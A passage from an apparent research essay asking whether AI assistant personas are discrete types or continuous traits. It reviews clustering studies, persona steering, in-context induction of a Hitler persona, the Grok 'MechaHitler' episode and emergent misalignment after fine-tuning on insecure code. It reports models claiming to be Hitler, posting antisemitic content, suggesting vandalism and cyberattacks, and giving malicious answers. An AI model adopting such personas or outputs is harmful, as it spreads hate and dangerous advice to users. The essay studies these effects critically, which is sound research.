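Here π_c is the share of cases in cloud c, μ_c is its centre, and Σ_c describes its width and tilt. A program starts from guessed centres, works out the probability that each point belongs to each cloud, adjusts the clouds to fit those probabilities, and repeats until the clouds stop changing. In the invented example, a conversation with a warmth score of 0.3 would have a 79% chance of coming from the companion, judging by warmth alone.

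Researchers fit models with different numbers of clouds and usually keep the one with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2 × (log-likelihood) + m × ln N

where m is the number of quantities the model has to estimate and N is the number of cases. Extra clouds always improve the fit, which lowers the first term, but they also raise the second.

In 2018, Gerlach and colleagues applied this method to the Big Five scores of more than 1.5 million people and reported four personality types. To decide which clusters were meaningful, they checked whether more people scored near each cluster's centre than would be expected if the five traits were independent.

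In a 2020 commentary that borrows the original paper's title, *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types*, Katahira, Kunisato and colleagues showed how this procedure can find types where none exist. They generated artificial data from a single lopsided hump. The best-fitting model had seven clouds, because a program that has only symmetrical clouds must combine several to make a lopsided shape. Three of the seven passed as meaningful. For this to happen, the two artificial traits also had to depend on each other.

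The real scores had both features, and questionnaires easily produce a skew because nobody can score above the top answer. When Freudenstein and colleagues reanalysed one of the original datasets, only 42% of people belonged to any of the four types, compared with 45.5% of cases in the artificial data that belonged to one of the three false types. Katahira and colleagues didn't measure how much the skew had affected the original result, so they regard the question as open.

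The number of human types also varies between studies. According to *Personality types revisited*, several studies with more than 1,000 participants support five clusters and others support three. Specht and colleagues found three in a German sample and four in an Australian one. Two of the four types Gerlach and colleagues reported had profiles that nobody had found before. If the types were real, they should recur more consistently across studies.

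Skew is probably a worse problem with AI assistants. A well-trained assistant should score near the bottom of a hostility or deceit scale in almost every conversation, with a thin tail of bad ones. *A New Method to Interpret Cluster Analysis Results* warns that long tails can produce clusters whose members are quite unlike each other. A mixture model might well fit a separate cluster to the tail, which a researcher might then name the evil persona. Before accepting that name, it would be worth checking whether a single skewed curve fits the scores equally well.

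Clusters of conversations may also reflect differences in what users ask for. If an assistant is brisk about code and gentle about grief, a mixture model fitted to both kinds of conversation could produce a "coder" cluster and a "counsellor" cluster, even if the assistant has a single persona. To find distinct personas, researchers would have to look for clusters among conversations with the same kind of request.

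### Taxometric analysis

Psychologists have a family of methods, called taxometric analysis, for choosing between types and scales. According to *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis*, it began with the psychologist Paul Meehl and his co-workers, who wanted to know whether a discrete cause, or taxon, lay behind people's scores.

One of these methods is MAMBAC ("mean above minus below a cut"). In the invented example, a researcher would sort the conversations by warmth, cut the list at some point, and subtract the average humour below the cut from the average above it. They would then move the cut and repeat the calculation. The results below follow from the loadings given earlier, with normally distributed noise.

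| Share of conversations above the cut | Difference in humour, two characters | Difference in humour, one normal scale |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.63 | 1.04 |
| 25% | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| 75% | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 95% | 0.63 | 1.04 |

With two characters, the difference is greatest when the cut is in the middle, where it separates companions from clerks most cleanly. A cut near the top leaves most of the companions below it, mixed with the clerks. With a continuous scale, the difference is greatest at the ends, because a cut there isolates the most extreme conversations. The two curves therefore have opposite shapes, even though the covariances are identical.

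*Clarifying Boundaries of Binge Eating Disorder and Psychiatric Comorbidity* gives the method's usual requirement that each measure should separate the supposed groups by at least 1.25 standard deviations. Warmth and humour would qualify, but curiosity, at 1.15, would not. The measures should also be much less correlated within each group than in the whole sample.

Real curves are rarely as tidy as those in the table, so researchers compare them with curves from simulated data. They simulate some datasets with two categories and others with a continuous scale, matching the real data's sample size and number of measures, and see which kind resembles the real data more. *Probing the overarching continuum theory* did this after sorting children with autism or ADHD into clusters that seemed to differ mainly in severity. Clusters of that sort may just be ranges on a continuous scale.

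A common summary of the comparison is the comparison curve fit index (CCFI):

CCFI = (misfit to the continuous simulation) / (misfit to the continuous simulation + misfit to the categorical simulation)

Index values near 0 favour a scale, those near 1 favour categories, and those near 0.5 are ambiguous. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents*, which concerns traits such as a lack of guilt and empathy, reports an average index of 0.316, so the categorical simulation fitted about half as well as the continuous one. Separate analyses of boys and girls also supported a continuum.

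"Dimensions over categories", a 2020 meta-analysis by Haslam and colleagues, pooled many taxometric studies and found that human psychological differences are usually continuous. Types therefore have a poor record in psychology, but it's unclear how much this should count against them in AI. Many small influences shape human personality, and they tend to add up to smooth distributions. A developer can deliberately train a model to have a single character, and nothing comparable happens to people.

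No taxometric study of language models appears to have been published, although one could easily have been missed. Studying a single model this way would be fairly easy, because the model can produce thousands of conversations to score. Comparing whole assistants would be harder, because taxometric analysis generally needs hundreds of cases and there aren't hundreds of independently developed assistants.

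### Six types from nine models

Researchers have nevertheless sorted small numbers of assistants into types. In *Analyzing Cognitive Differences Among Large Language Models*, Li, Li and Wan (2025) asked 28 models how far they agreed with 640 statements about authority, equality, personal freedom and fate. They reduced the answers of nine of these models to four scores each and fitted Gaussian mixture models to the scores. They reported six personas, including "Disillusioned Egalitarian" and "Detached Analyst". They take this to show that the language models hold coherent worldviews and aren't "simply interpolating across ideological spectrums".

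Nine models are too few to support this conclusion. Three of the six personas contain one model each, and the other three contain two each. Describing six clusters in four dimensions takes 24 numbers for their centres and five for their relative sizes, plus more for their widths, but the data contain only 36 numbers. Li and colleagues also tried only two to six clusters, so they never tested whether one would be enough, and the number they selected, six, was the largest they allowed.

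The boundaries between the clusters look arbitrary too. Llama 3.3 70B is about 0.08 units from both DeepSeek-V3, which shares its "Competitive Centrist" persona, and GPT-4o, which is a "Structured Institutionalist". On the original scale from 1 to 5, average agreement with statements in favour of hierarchy was 3.69 for GPT-4o and 3.64 for Llama.

The names may be misleading as well. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Llama agreed most strongly with egalitarian statements, yet all three are below average on egalitarianism, one of the four condensed scores. A factor model can fit just as well with one of its scales reversed, which may have happened here. If so, the model named the "Disillusioned Egalitarian" could be one of the less egalitarian ones.

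*Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) grouped six models by their answers to a Big Five questionnaire. It used Ward's method, which starts with each model in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variation within clusters, until only one is left. This method always produces a tree of groups, even for six models spaced evenly along a single scale, so the tree can't show that there are any types.

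The researchers suggest that the groups reflect the models' architecture, including the attention mechanism, which relates each piece of text to the others. But with so few models, almost any grouping will match some feature of their design. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B ended up in different groups even though both use grouped-query attention, and Mistral was grouped with a Gemma model that uses another mechanism. *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Bhandari, Naseem and colleagues, 2025) reports distinct profiles even among models of the same family.

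A questionnaire can also assign types directly. *Do LLMs Possess a Personality?* (2023) gave six models the Myers–Briggs questionnaire and concluded that they had different personality types, such as ENTJ for ChatGPT. Some models, including Bloom 7B, had only slight preferences on the questionnaire's scales but still received four-letter types.

### Telling two models apart

A program that can identify a model from its answers may seem to have found a type. But a large number of small differences is enough to identify something. Suppose that two assistants differ in warmth by 0.2 standard deviations, so that their replies overlap almost completely. Someone who guessed the assistant from the warmth of one reply would be right 54% of the time. Averaging over n independent replies reduces the noise by a factor of √n, which gives

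accuracy = Φ(0.1 × √n)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The accuracy is 84% with 100 replies and 98% with 400.

Suppose that a company releases a third assistant exactly halfway between the other two. With 1,600 replies, the same method could tell it from either neighbour 98% of the time. Further assistants could fill the remaining gaps, and each would still be identifiable given enough replies. High accuracy therefore shows that assistants differ consistently, but not that they are discrete types, because types require that nothing lies between them.

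### Clusters that come from the choice of roles

Researchers who study personas within a single model can collect far more data, but they have to decide which personas to ask for. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) assigned GPT-3.5 Turbo ten personalities, the highest and lowest extremes of each Big Five trait. They chose these to be as far as possible from the model's default. The questionnaire scores formed "distinct clusters at opposite ends of the same dimension".

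Huang and colleagues reasonably took this as evidence that the model understood the personalities, but it is not evidence of types, because they never asked for moderate openness or slightly low agreeableness. When Serapio-García and colleagues used graded prompts, at least one other model produced intermediate scores. The gap in Huang and colleagues' data may exist only because they left out the middle of the scale.

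The same researchers found another false cluster when they tested GPT-3.5's default personality. They gave it 2,500 versions of the questionnaire, varying the instructions, wording, language, answer labels and answer order. Most of the results fell in one region, but 77 lay well away from it. Someone who saw only the plot might have mistaken these for a second personality. Nearly all of them came from Arabic or Chinese versions with numbered answers that ran from agreement to disagreement. The researchers suspect that the model had trouble interpreting the numbers. If it took 1 to mean "strongly disagree" when it meant "strongly agree", an openness score of 4.1 would become 1.9.

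*PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026), a much larger study, found structure that is harder to dismiss. The researchers gave about 2,000 persona descriptions to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and each model answered 40 questions as each persona. They represented each persona as a single point by averaging the model's activations over its answers and subtracting the average for answers with no persona. They estimated that the points varied in 15 to 23 dimensions, depending on the model and layer.

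They also report that the points lie on a curved surface. To measure the curvature between two personas, they compared the distance between the personas with the average distance needed to move one persona's neighbours onto the other's:

curvature = 1 − (distance between neighbourhoods) / (distance between personas)

Two personas that are 10 units apart have a curvature of 0.2 if their neighbourhoods are 8 apart, and −0.2 if their neighbourhoods are 12 apart. Teachers, doctors and engineers tended to have positive curvature and formed dense, partly overlapping clusters, while fictional characters had negative curvature and were scattered in isolated spots.

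This contrast depends heavily on how the researchers chose the personas. About 1,500 came from a collection covering professions, demographic groups and sets of values. The other 500 were literary characters, and the researchers favoured those with rare combinations of traits. Characters chosen for being unusual will have few close neighbours, whereas a list with many professionals is bound to contain some who are alike.

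Xu and colleagues checked whether uneven crowding explained the curvature. They divided the personas into five groups by local density and found that professionals and fictional characters still differed within each group. This is decent evidence that the curvature doesn't just measure crowding. It doesn't show what would happen with a different list of personas, such as one with hundreds of doctors from novels or ordinary people with unusual values. The professionals and fictional characters also came from different collections, so the way their descriptions were written may have contributed to the difference.

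The steering experiment is more informative about types, because it tested intermediate personas. One method moved in a straight line between two personas, while the other followed a chain of neighbouring personas and so stayed close to points the model had already produced. For the pairs whose routes differed most, human judges rated the naturalness of dialogues along the way at 3.91 out of 5 for the chain and 3.18 for the straight line. For pairs whose routes barely differed, the ratings were 3.72 and 3.65.

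The straight route between two personas seems to cross regions where the model has no coherent character, as we would expect if personas were discrete types. But the model could reach one persona from the other through coherent intermediate ones, which counts against a gap that completely separates them. Both results could fit a trait view if the scales are curved, though a developer could then no longer control a persona by simple addition.

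The chain method could have missed small types. It linked each persona to its nearest neighbours, about 110 in Llama 3.1 8B, so any cluster smaller than that had to have links to personas outside it. A better test would look for dense groups joined by only a few links with strongly negative curvature. Averages for professionals and fictional characters can't show whether such groups exist.

### Personas that are either on or off

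Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, searched two models for the internal directions that represent a persona. Some of their six personas, such as using emoji, writing in capitals and sounding frustrated, are closer to single habits than to characters. For each persona, they recorded the models' activations on the same maths problems with and without an instruction to adopt it.

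They trained a simple classifier to find the direction w that best separated the two sets, then removed that direction from every activation h:

h′ = h − (h · w) w

where w has length 1. They trained a new classifier on what remained, removed its direction as well, and continued until a classifier could do no better than chance. In the small example used earlier for flattery, h was (2, 5, 1) and the direction was (0.6, 0, 0.8). Removing the direction leaves (0.8, 5, −0.6), which contains no trace of flattery along that line but may still contain some along another.

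For the emoji persona, the classifier was perfectly accurate with its first direction. This is unsurprising because every prompt either contained the emoji instruction or didn't, and none included an instruction to use an occasional emoji. The accuracy therefore shows that the model registers the instruction, but it doesn't show that personas that use emoji are a discrete type.

Malik and ElSherief's other results fit traits better. A persona generally became more noticeable as they raised the multiplier on the part of an activation that lay in the persona's directions. Using more of the emoji directions also raised the average number of emoji per answer from 9.5 to 13.5. Even this simple habit seems to involve several directions and to vary in strength. However, they tested only five multipliers, from −2 to 2, which is too few to rule out a jump between them.

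### The missing population

Psychologists can at least try to draw a random sample of people, but nobody knows what a random sample of personas would be. A list of 275 roles, a collection of 2,000 descriptions and a set of ten extremes each define a different population and could produce different clusters from the same model.

Researchers could sample personas from real conversations. This would show which personas users commonly meet, but most would be close to the default assistant, and any clusters would partly reflect what people use the product for. Researchers could also let a base model write freely and classify the speakers it produces, but this would describe the model before post-training.

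To decide between types and scales, it may be better to test intermediate roles deliberately than to look for a representative sample. If two roles seem to belong to separate clusters, researchers could write a series of descriptions that run from one to the other, collect many replies to each, and plot the replies individually. If even the halfway description produced two separate groups of replies, the choice of roles would be unlikely to explain the gap between the clusters. If the replies changed smoothly from one role to the other, the original clusters probably resulted from testing only the two ends.

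## Whether prompts and context change a persona gradually or suddenly

Researchers can look for a gap between personas by writing a series of descriptions that run from one role to another. They can also choose one target persona and keep adding evidence for it to the context, the text that a model reads before it replies. The model's weights stay the same, so researchers can add one sentence at a time and see where the replies change.

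If personas are types, each new piece of evidence raises the odds that the next reply will come from the second character. The average across replies changes, but each reply should still have the opinions, manner and claimed name of just one character, so these traits should change together. If personas are positions on scales, a model halfway through the change should give replies halfway between the two characters. On the situational view, there should be no single turning point, because the same evidence should affect some questions early, others late and some not at all.

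The speed of a persona's change doesn't show whether personas are better modelled as discrete types or continuous traits. The mixture formula allows both slow and fast changes, and a trait can also change quickly under a strong enough push.

### Evidence and starting odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give an equation for how many examples it takes to change a model's persona. They consider two hypotheses: that the model should behave as the target persona, or that it should behave in any other way. They measure the model's belief in the target persona in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because evidence that multiplies the odds simply adds to their logarithm:

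log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the log-odds before any examples, which is negative for a persona the model rarely shows. N is the number of examples in the context, and γ is the weight of the evidence they provide. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, makes later examples count for less than earlier ones, as previous studies of long prompts found. The last term is the effect of steering, where m is the steering strength and a is the model's sensitivity to it.

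Steering adds the same vector to the activations regardless of the text. If the log-odds of a persona rise in proportion to how far the activations lie along its direction, steering adds a constant to those log-odds. Bigelow and colleagues interpret this as a change in the model's prior belief (its belief before seeing any evidence) and the examples as the evidence.

The probability of the persona is then

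P = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

In a simplified example without steering, the log-odds might start at −6 and rise by one with each fact. The odds start at about 1 to 400, and each fact multiplies them by about 2.7. The probability is 0.2% with no facts, 12% after four, 50% after six, 88% after eight and 98% after ten. The first two facts raise it by less than two percentage points, while the fifth and sixth raise it by 38. Each fact adds the same amount to the log-odds, so the apparent jump comes entirely from converting log-odds into probabilities.

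Steering that adds two units would move the midpoint from six facts to four. The reduction is larger when later examples count for less. If α is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N, and a model starting at −6 needs 36 examples to reach 50%. Steering by two units towards the persona reduces that to 16, and steering by two units away from it raises it to 64. A small change in either the prompt or the steering can have almost no effect far from the midpoint and a large effect near it.

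### Tests on yes-or-no questions

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. For each persona they had 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a given statement. "Yes" suited the persona in half of them and "No" in the other half, so the model couldn't match the persona just by agreeing. They put up to 128 questions into the context, with answers that suited the persona, and recorded the probability that the model's answer to a new question would also suit it. They repeated this at 33 steering strengths, with 100 random sequences of examples for each combination.

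Bigelow and colleagues estimated the equation's four constants from some steering strengths, and the equation then predicted the results very well for strengths they had left out. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five personas. The equation also predicted how many examples it would take to reach the midpoint, with a correlation of 0.97. Results were similar for two other small models and for Llama 3.1 70B, which began to match the personas after only a few examples. The fit was a little worse (0.87) for dispositions the model already tended to show.

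It's impressive that such a simple equation can predict the combined effect of examples and steering. But the test was fairly easy in one respect, because most of the held-out steering strengths were close to ones the researchers had used to estimate the constants.

The equation also works only within a limited range. When Bigelow and colleagues steered too hard, the probability of the persona's answer went to 50% no matter how many examples the context contained. They interpret this as the model breaking down, so a score of 50% doesn't always mean that a model is halfway between two personas. In another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

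The equation's main limitation for the dispute between types and traits is that it assumes two alternatives from the start. It can represent a slightly narcissistic model only as one with a small chance of being a narcissist. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only binary concepts, apart from one task with three labels that did not involve personas. They also fitted the equation to averages, and it matches the raw data less well.

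### A persona inferred from harmless facts

Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, looked for the same curve in open-ended answers. They gave Llama 3.3 70B questions and answers about details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace, daily habits and favourite music. Each fact was harmless, and none was enough to identify him on its own.

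In separate conversations, they then asked the model five questions about its identity, including its name, birthplace and year of birth. They also asked five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world and which historical figures it would invite to dinner. They collected 20 replies to each question for each number of facts. Another model judged whether the identity replies matched Hitler and scored the other replies from 0 to 100 for alignment, roughly how well they suited a well-behaved assistant.

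The share of replies in which the model claimed to be Hitler followed an S-shaped curve, reaching 50% at about six facts and nearly 100% by fifteen. The alignment score fell from about 92 to about 53, and Berczi and colleagues report only 20 to 30 with 32 facts. Since the facts included no political or moral statements, the model must have drawn on what it had learned about Hitler during training. Supporters of discrete types would expect this, because evidence about one part of the character changed the rest.

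However, Hitler is a particular person, and any person has a position on every trait scale. A model that identified him from the facts could adopt all of his positions at once, even if people varied continuously with no gaps between them. Better evidence for types would be several different sets of clues that all led the model to adopt the same few characters.

Up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or old bird names in the context produced essentially no change in persona, although fine-tuning on the bird names had made a model answer as though it were in the nineteenth century. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the context has to point to a coherent persona that is common in the training data. This restriction is useful for the type view because, without it, every possible speaker might count as a type.

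Other results fit a switch between whole characters less well. GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler in about 90% of replies, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. If those replies came from the same character that Llama played, GPT-4.1's score should have fallen much further. GPT-4.1 may have a milder version of the character, or it may adopt Hitler's biography without most of his views.

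The choice of questions also mattered. When Berczi and colleagues asked Llama a broader set of 38 questions, its average alignment fell only from about 91 to about 74, partly because the persona had fairly little effect on the answers to many of them, especially those about AI and society. This gives some support to the situational view, though even a thoroughly unpleasant character can answer ordinary questions normally.

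Which model changes persona more easily seems to depend on the persona. GPT-4.1 resisted the Hitler persona better than Llama did, but it adopted the persona of the killer from the first *Terminator* film much more easily. After one example, about 44% of GPT-4.1's replies showed that persona, whereas Llama needed 32 examples to reach about 30%. In Bigelow and colleagues' equation, the starting odds and the weight of the evidence would have to differ for each combination of model and persona.

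Berczi and colleagues also mixed facts about Hitler with an equal number of ordinary AI answers, and put formatting markers around the facts. The model claimed to be Hitler in nearly all replies to questions with the markers, but stayed closer to the assistant without them. Moving the markers to the AI answers reversed the result. The model had evidence for both personas in its context and kept them largely apart instead of blending them, which fits a type view. But the markers were an obvious cue for which persona to use, so the model may simply have learned to follow them.

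### How little evidence is enough

Models can infer a persona from evidence much less informative than biographical details. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* describes an experiment in which models inferred information about an earlier persona from yes-or-no answers to nonsensical questions, then acted on it when answering questions about safety. The paper reports that the nonsensical questions were the same for every persona, so only the pattern of answers could have carried the information.

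Even with only two possible characters, the change from one to the other can look gradual when plotted against the number of answers, if each answer is weak evidence. Suppose one character would answer "yes" to each of a set of questions 60% of the time and the other would do so 40% of the time. A "yes" then multiplies the odds in favour of the first character by 1.5, which adds about 0.41 to the log-odds, and a "no" subtracts the same amount. If the first character wrote the answers, each one adds 0.08 on average. It would take about 74 answers to move the log-odds from −6 to 0, compared with six facts in the earlier example.

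### Inferring a role or changing persona

A sudden change in replies may show only that the model has inferred which role the user wants it to play. A person solving a riddle can also go from having no idea to being certain within a few clues, while their character stays the same.

When a reader tried to replicate the Hitler experiment by putting 15 facts into a single message, Llama sometimes responded that the user seemed to be building a profile of someone. In one reply, it described this person as probably holding traditional views on gender, but gave a neutral answer itself. Berczi and colleagues said they had seen similar behaviour, and agreed that persona change through facts in context is "largely role-play". They still think it is related to persona change from fine-tuning, because many models also adopt the character's typical behaviour.

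*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) supports the role-play interpretation. The researchers trained simple classifiers on Llama 3.3 70B's activations and found that prompts and facts in context both left the model's representations of which statements are true largely unchanged. The S-shaped curve therefore describes what the model says, and the assistant persona may still be present underneath.

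### The same curve from a smooth trait

An S-shaped curve doesn't require two characters. Imagine a trait scale from 0, the default assistant, to 100, the target persona. The model starts with a tendency towards the assistant that carries as much weight as six facts, and each new fact points to 100. After n facts, its position is the weighted average

position = 100 × n / (n + 6)

This rises smoothly, and more slowly as the facts accumulate. Now suppose that someone asks a yes-or-no question, and that the chance of a "yes" depends on how far the model is above or below 50:

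P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(position − 50)/5))

The table compares this invented trait with the earlier two-character example, assuming the first character always says "no" and the second always says "yes".

| Facts | Chance of "yes", two characters | Position on the trait scale | Chance of "yes", smooth trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0 | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 2% | 25 | 1% |
| 4 | 12% | 40 | 12% |
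| 6 | 50% | 50 | 50% |
| 8 | 88% | 57 | 81% |
| 10 | 98% | 63 | 92% |

Between four and eight facts, the trait moves only 17 points along its scale, but the share of "yes" answers rises from 12% to 81%. With 100 replies at each step, the sampling error at eight facts would be three or four percentage points, so the two accounts would be hard to tell apart. Someone fitting curves to real data could also bring the two accounts closer by adjusting the constants.

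The type and trait accounts can make identical predictions for the data that Bigelow and colleagues collected. Psychologists often score tests by assuming that the log-odds of a "yes" rise linearly with a person's position on a trait. We can likewise read the right-hand side of the belief-dynamics equation as a model's position on a scale of narcissism, instead of its belief in a narcissistic character, without changing any prediction. The equation's excellent fit is good evidence that the effects of examples and steering add together, but it doesn't favour types over traits.

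The identity curve for Hitler has the same weakness, because a judge scored each reply as a match or not. The alignment score suits the question better because it can take intermediate values, but an average of 53 could still come either from replies that all scored about 53 or from a mixture of high and very low scores.

### Graded prompts and steering

A graded system prompt can describe a moderate persona directly, for example by asking for mild flattery, whereas each added fact about Hitler is more evidence for the same persona. Graded prompts can therefore show that a model can adopt a persona in the middle of a scale, but not that it passes through the middle as evidence for an extreme persona builds up.

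Chen and colleagues used graded prompts to test how well persona vectors predict behaviour. Much of the vectors' success could have come from telling the two ends of the range apart. A more informative test is whether projections predict the trait among prompts of the same kind, and here Chen and colleagues found more modest correlations. The vectors are therefore better established as detectors of large shifts than as measures of small ones.

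Steering gives finer control than wording, but its results depend on the model. Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles, such as researcher and lawyer, that models normally play while still identifying as an AI. They then asked questions such as "Who are you?" while steering the models away from the Assistant. Stronger steering made other personas more common, most of all in Llama, whose personas were evenly split between human and nonhuman. Qwen's were more often human than nonhuman, and in the economist role it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Gemma's were rarely human and usually nonhuman.

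With even stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to the mystical persona. An equation with only two alternatives can't describe this sequence, but a supporter of types could give each character its own starting odds and sensitivity to steering. A character with very low starting odds and high sensitivity would appear only at high strengths, as the mystic does. A supporter of traits could say that the human and the mystic are at different distances from the assistant. Both explanations fit the shares of replies in each category.

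### Single replies at the midpoint

To tell the two accounts apart, researchers need to look at individual replies when the model is about halfway through the change. Suppose the assistant's replies score about 90 for alignment and the target persona's about 20. At the midpoint, both accounts might predict an average of 55. If the model is switching between types, about half the replies should score near 90 and half near 20. If a trait is changing smoothly, most should score near 55. A few dozen replies would be enough to see a difference that large.

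No published study appears to have reported this comparison. Bigelow and colleagues recorded the probabilities of single-word answers, which can't be intermediate. Berczi and colleagues had suitable replies to their unrelated questions but reported only the average scores. They mention in a footnote that their early results contain several "subpersonas": one speaks as the character while aware of imitating it, another describes the character in the third person, and another shows no awareness of imitating anyone. This suggests distinct kinds of reply, but it is little evidence of whether any of them express an outlook halfway between the assistant's and Hitler's.

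A gradual rise in an average can hide the fact that a model adopts some personas almost completely and others not at all. Sturgeon and colleagues added facts about 15 historical personas to Llama's context and measured the share of replies that adopted each persona's identity. The average share rose fairly gradually and reached only 50% at 32 facts, but the model adopted famous characters in 80–100% of replies and more obscure ones in none.

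The same data allow a rough check on whether identity and outlook change together. A system prompt that named the character produced an identity score of 100% and an average outlook score of 59. With no prompt or facts, the outlook score was 5.3. If every reply were either fully default or fully in character, the expected outlook score would be

(identity share × 59) + (remaining share × 5.3)

The last column of the table gives this estimate, and the other figures are averages that Sturgeon and colleagues report.

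| Facts | Identity adopted | Outlook score | Outlook expected from two kinds of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10.4% | 4.9 | 10.9 |
| 8 | 15.2% | 7.2 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 25.1% | 13.1 | 18.8 |
| 15 | 37.3% | 25.5 | 25.3 |
| 20 | 46.9% | 28.4 | 30.5 |
| 32 | 50.4% | 30.4 | 32.4 |

With 15 or more facts, the estimate is close to the actual scores, as expected if the model adopts identity and outlook together. With only six or eight facts, the outlook score is about half of what the estimate predicts, so the model seems to adopt the identity before the views. This may be because some identity questions are easier. A model given facts about a person's early life can often answer where they were born without adopting anything else about them. The close match at higher numbers of facts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it mostly reflects differences between famous and obscure characters.

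There is better evidence that intermediate replies exist, although it doesn't come from a test at the midpoint. Lu and colleagues mapped 275 roles. For each role, they averaged full and partial role-play separately, and kept a category only if it contained at least ten replies. This produced 448 role vectors for Gemma, so at least 173 of its roles must have had enough replies in both categories. The same calculation gives at least 188 roles for Qwen and 102 for Llama. However, ten replies out of 1,200 is a low threshold, and a supporter of types could describe partial role-play as the assistant persona putting on an act.

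In one steering experiment, Lu and colleagues told Llama to be an eco-extremist who promotes violence, then asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment. Without steering, it suggested vandalism and cyberattacks. When they steered it towards the Assistant, it suggested boycotts and reporting companies to regulators, which still serve the activist's cause but aren't crimes. Most of the steered replies in this experiment also answered the question harmlessly instead of refusing. They look more like points along a scale than a return to a character who refuses such requests, although the default assistant might well recommend boycotts too.

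A proper midpoint test would use one fixed set of facts in a fixed order. Bigelow and colleagues averaged over random sequences of examples. If some sequences are more persuasive than others, pooling them could make a sharp change look gradual, or produce two groups of replies even though each sequence produces only one. Researchers should also analyse each question separately, because a 50% identity score could mean that the model always answers the same half of the questions in character. They should score opinions, manner and claimed identity separately, because a model has to give one name or another even if its character is changing smoothly.

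### Grok in July 2025

A persona change in xAI's Grok shows how hard it is to tell these accounts apart outside an experiment. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed an update to code outside the language model. It said the update had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok susceptible to users' existing posts, including ones with extremist views.

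In a longer explanation from Grok's account, which the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced, xAI identified three instructions as the cause. One told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending politically correct people, another to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to reinforce opinions that users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech, instead of responding responsibly.

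This fits the belief-dynamics model quite well. The instructions could have raised the starting odds of an extremist persona, and hateful posts in a thread could then have supplied enough evidence to push those odds past the midpoint. The same thread might have had little effect before the update. But Elon Musk, who runs xAI, described the problem as a trait, and PolitiFact quotes him as saying that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. One of the instructions was also to match the tone of each post, so Grok's behaviour may simply have followed the conversation, as the situational view predicts.

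The update itself was sudden, so the suddenness of the episode doesn't help decide between these explanations. The posts that attracted attention were also probably the worst, and milder replies from the same day could easily have gone unnoticed. The name is doubtful evidence of a persona too, because xAI said a week later that the newer Grok 4, when asked for its surname, had searched the internet and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme, as Willison also records.

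xAI says it found the three instructions by running multiple ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what changes. If it published Grok's replies to the same threads with and without each instruction, researchers could check whether Grok became more extreme in step with the thread or jumped from ordinary replies to hateful ones.

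## Fine-tuning and whether it changes traits or the character

A persona that comes from the context disappears when that context is removed, which is one reason to suspect that the model is only playing a role. Fine-tuning can produce a persona that appears unprompted in new conversations. Researchers can also use it to test directly whether dispositions come in bundles, by training a model in one habit and seeing which others change.

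### Emergent misalignment

Betley found the best-known result of this kind by accident. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he was training a model to write insecure code for a different project, and when he asked it whether it was aligned, it answered no. He and his colleagues followed this up in 2025 by training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, while control models trained on secure code did not.

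Published rates of misalignment vary considerably with the model, the questions and the grader. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, give comparable figures for four models they trained on the same secure and insecure code. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o score the replies for alignment from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
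|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so some of their decline comes from fine-tuning itself. The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, which differ by 21 to 52 points.

If traits are continuous, training moved the models along a scale of something like malice, so all their replies should have become somewhat worse. Under the persona selection model, training made a malicious or sarcastic character more likely to appear. If the characters are separate, many replies should look normal and the rest should be thoroughly bad.

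The spread of the scores offers a rough check. Costa and Vicente report an average of 53.5 for the insecure version of Qwen3.5, with a standard error of 3.3 from 140 usable replies. If that is the usual standard error, the standard deviation of the individual scores was about

3.3 × √140 ≈ 39

Scores between 0 and 100 that form a single peak can't have a standard deviation above about 33. The replies therefore probably fell into at least two groups, as a mixture of characters would predict, instead of gathering around the average. But the calculation pools eight questions, and the result would look the same if some questions always got bad replies and others never did. A grader that tends to give extreme scores would also exaggerate the gap between the groups.

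### How training can amount to steering

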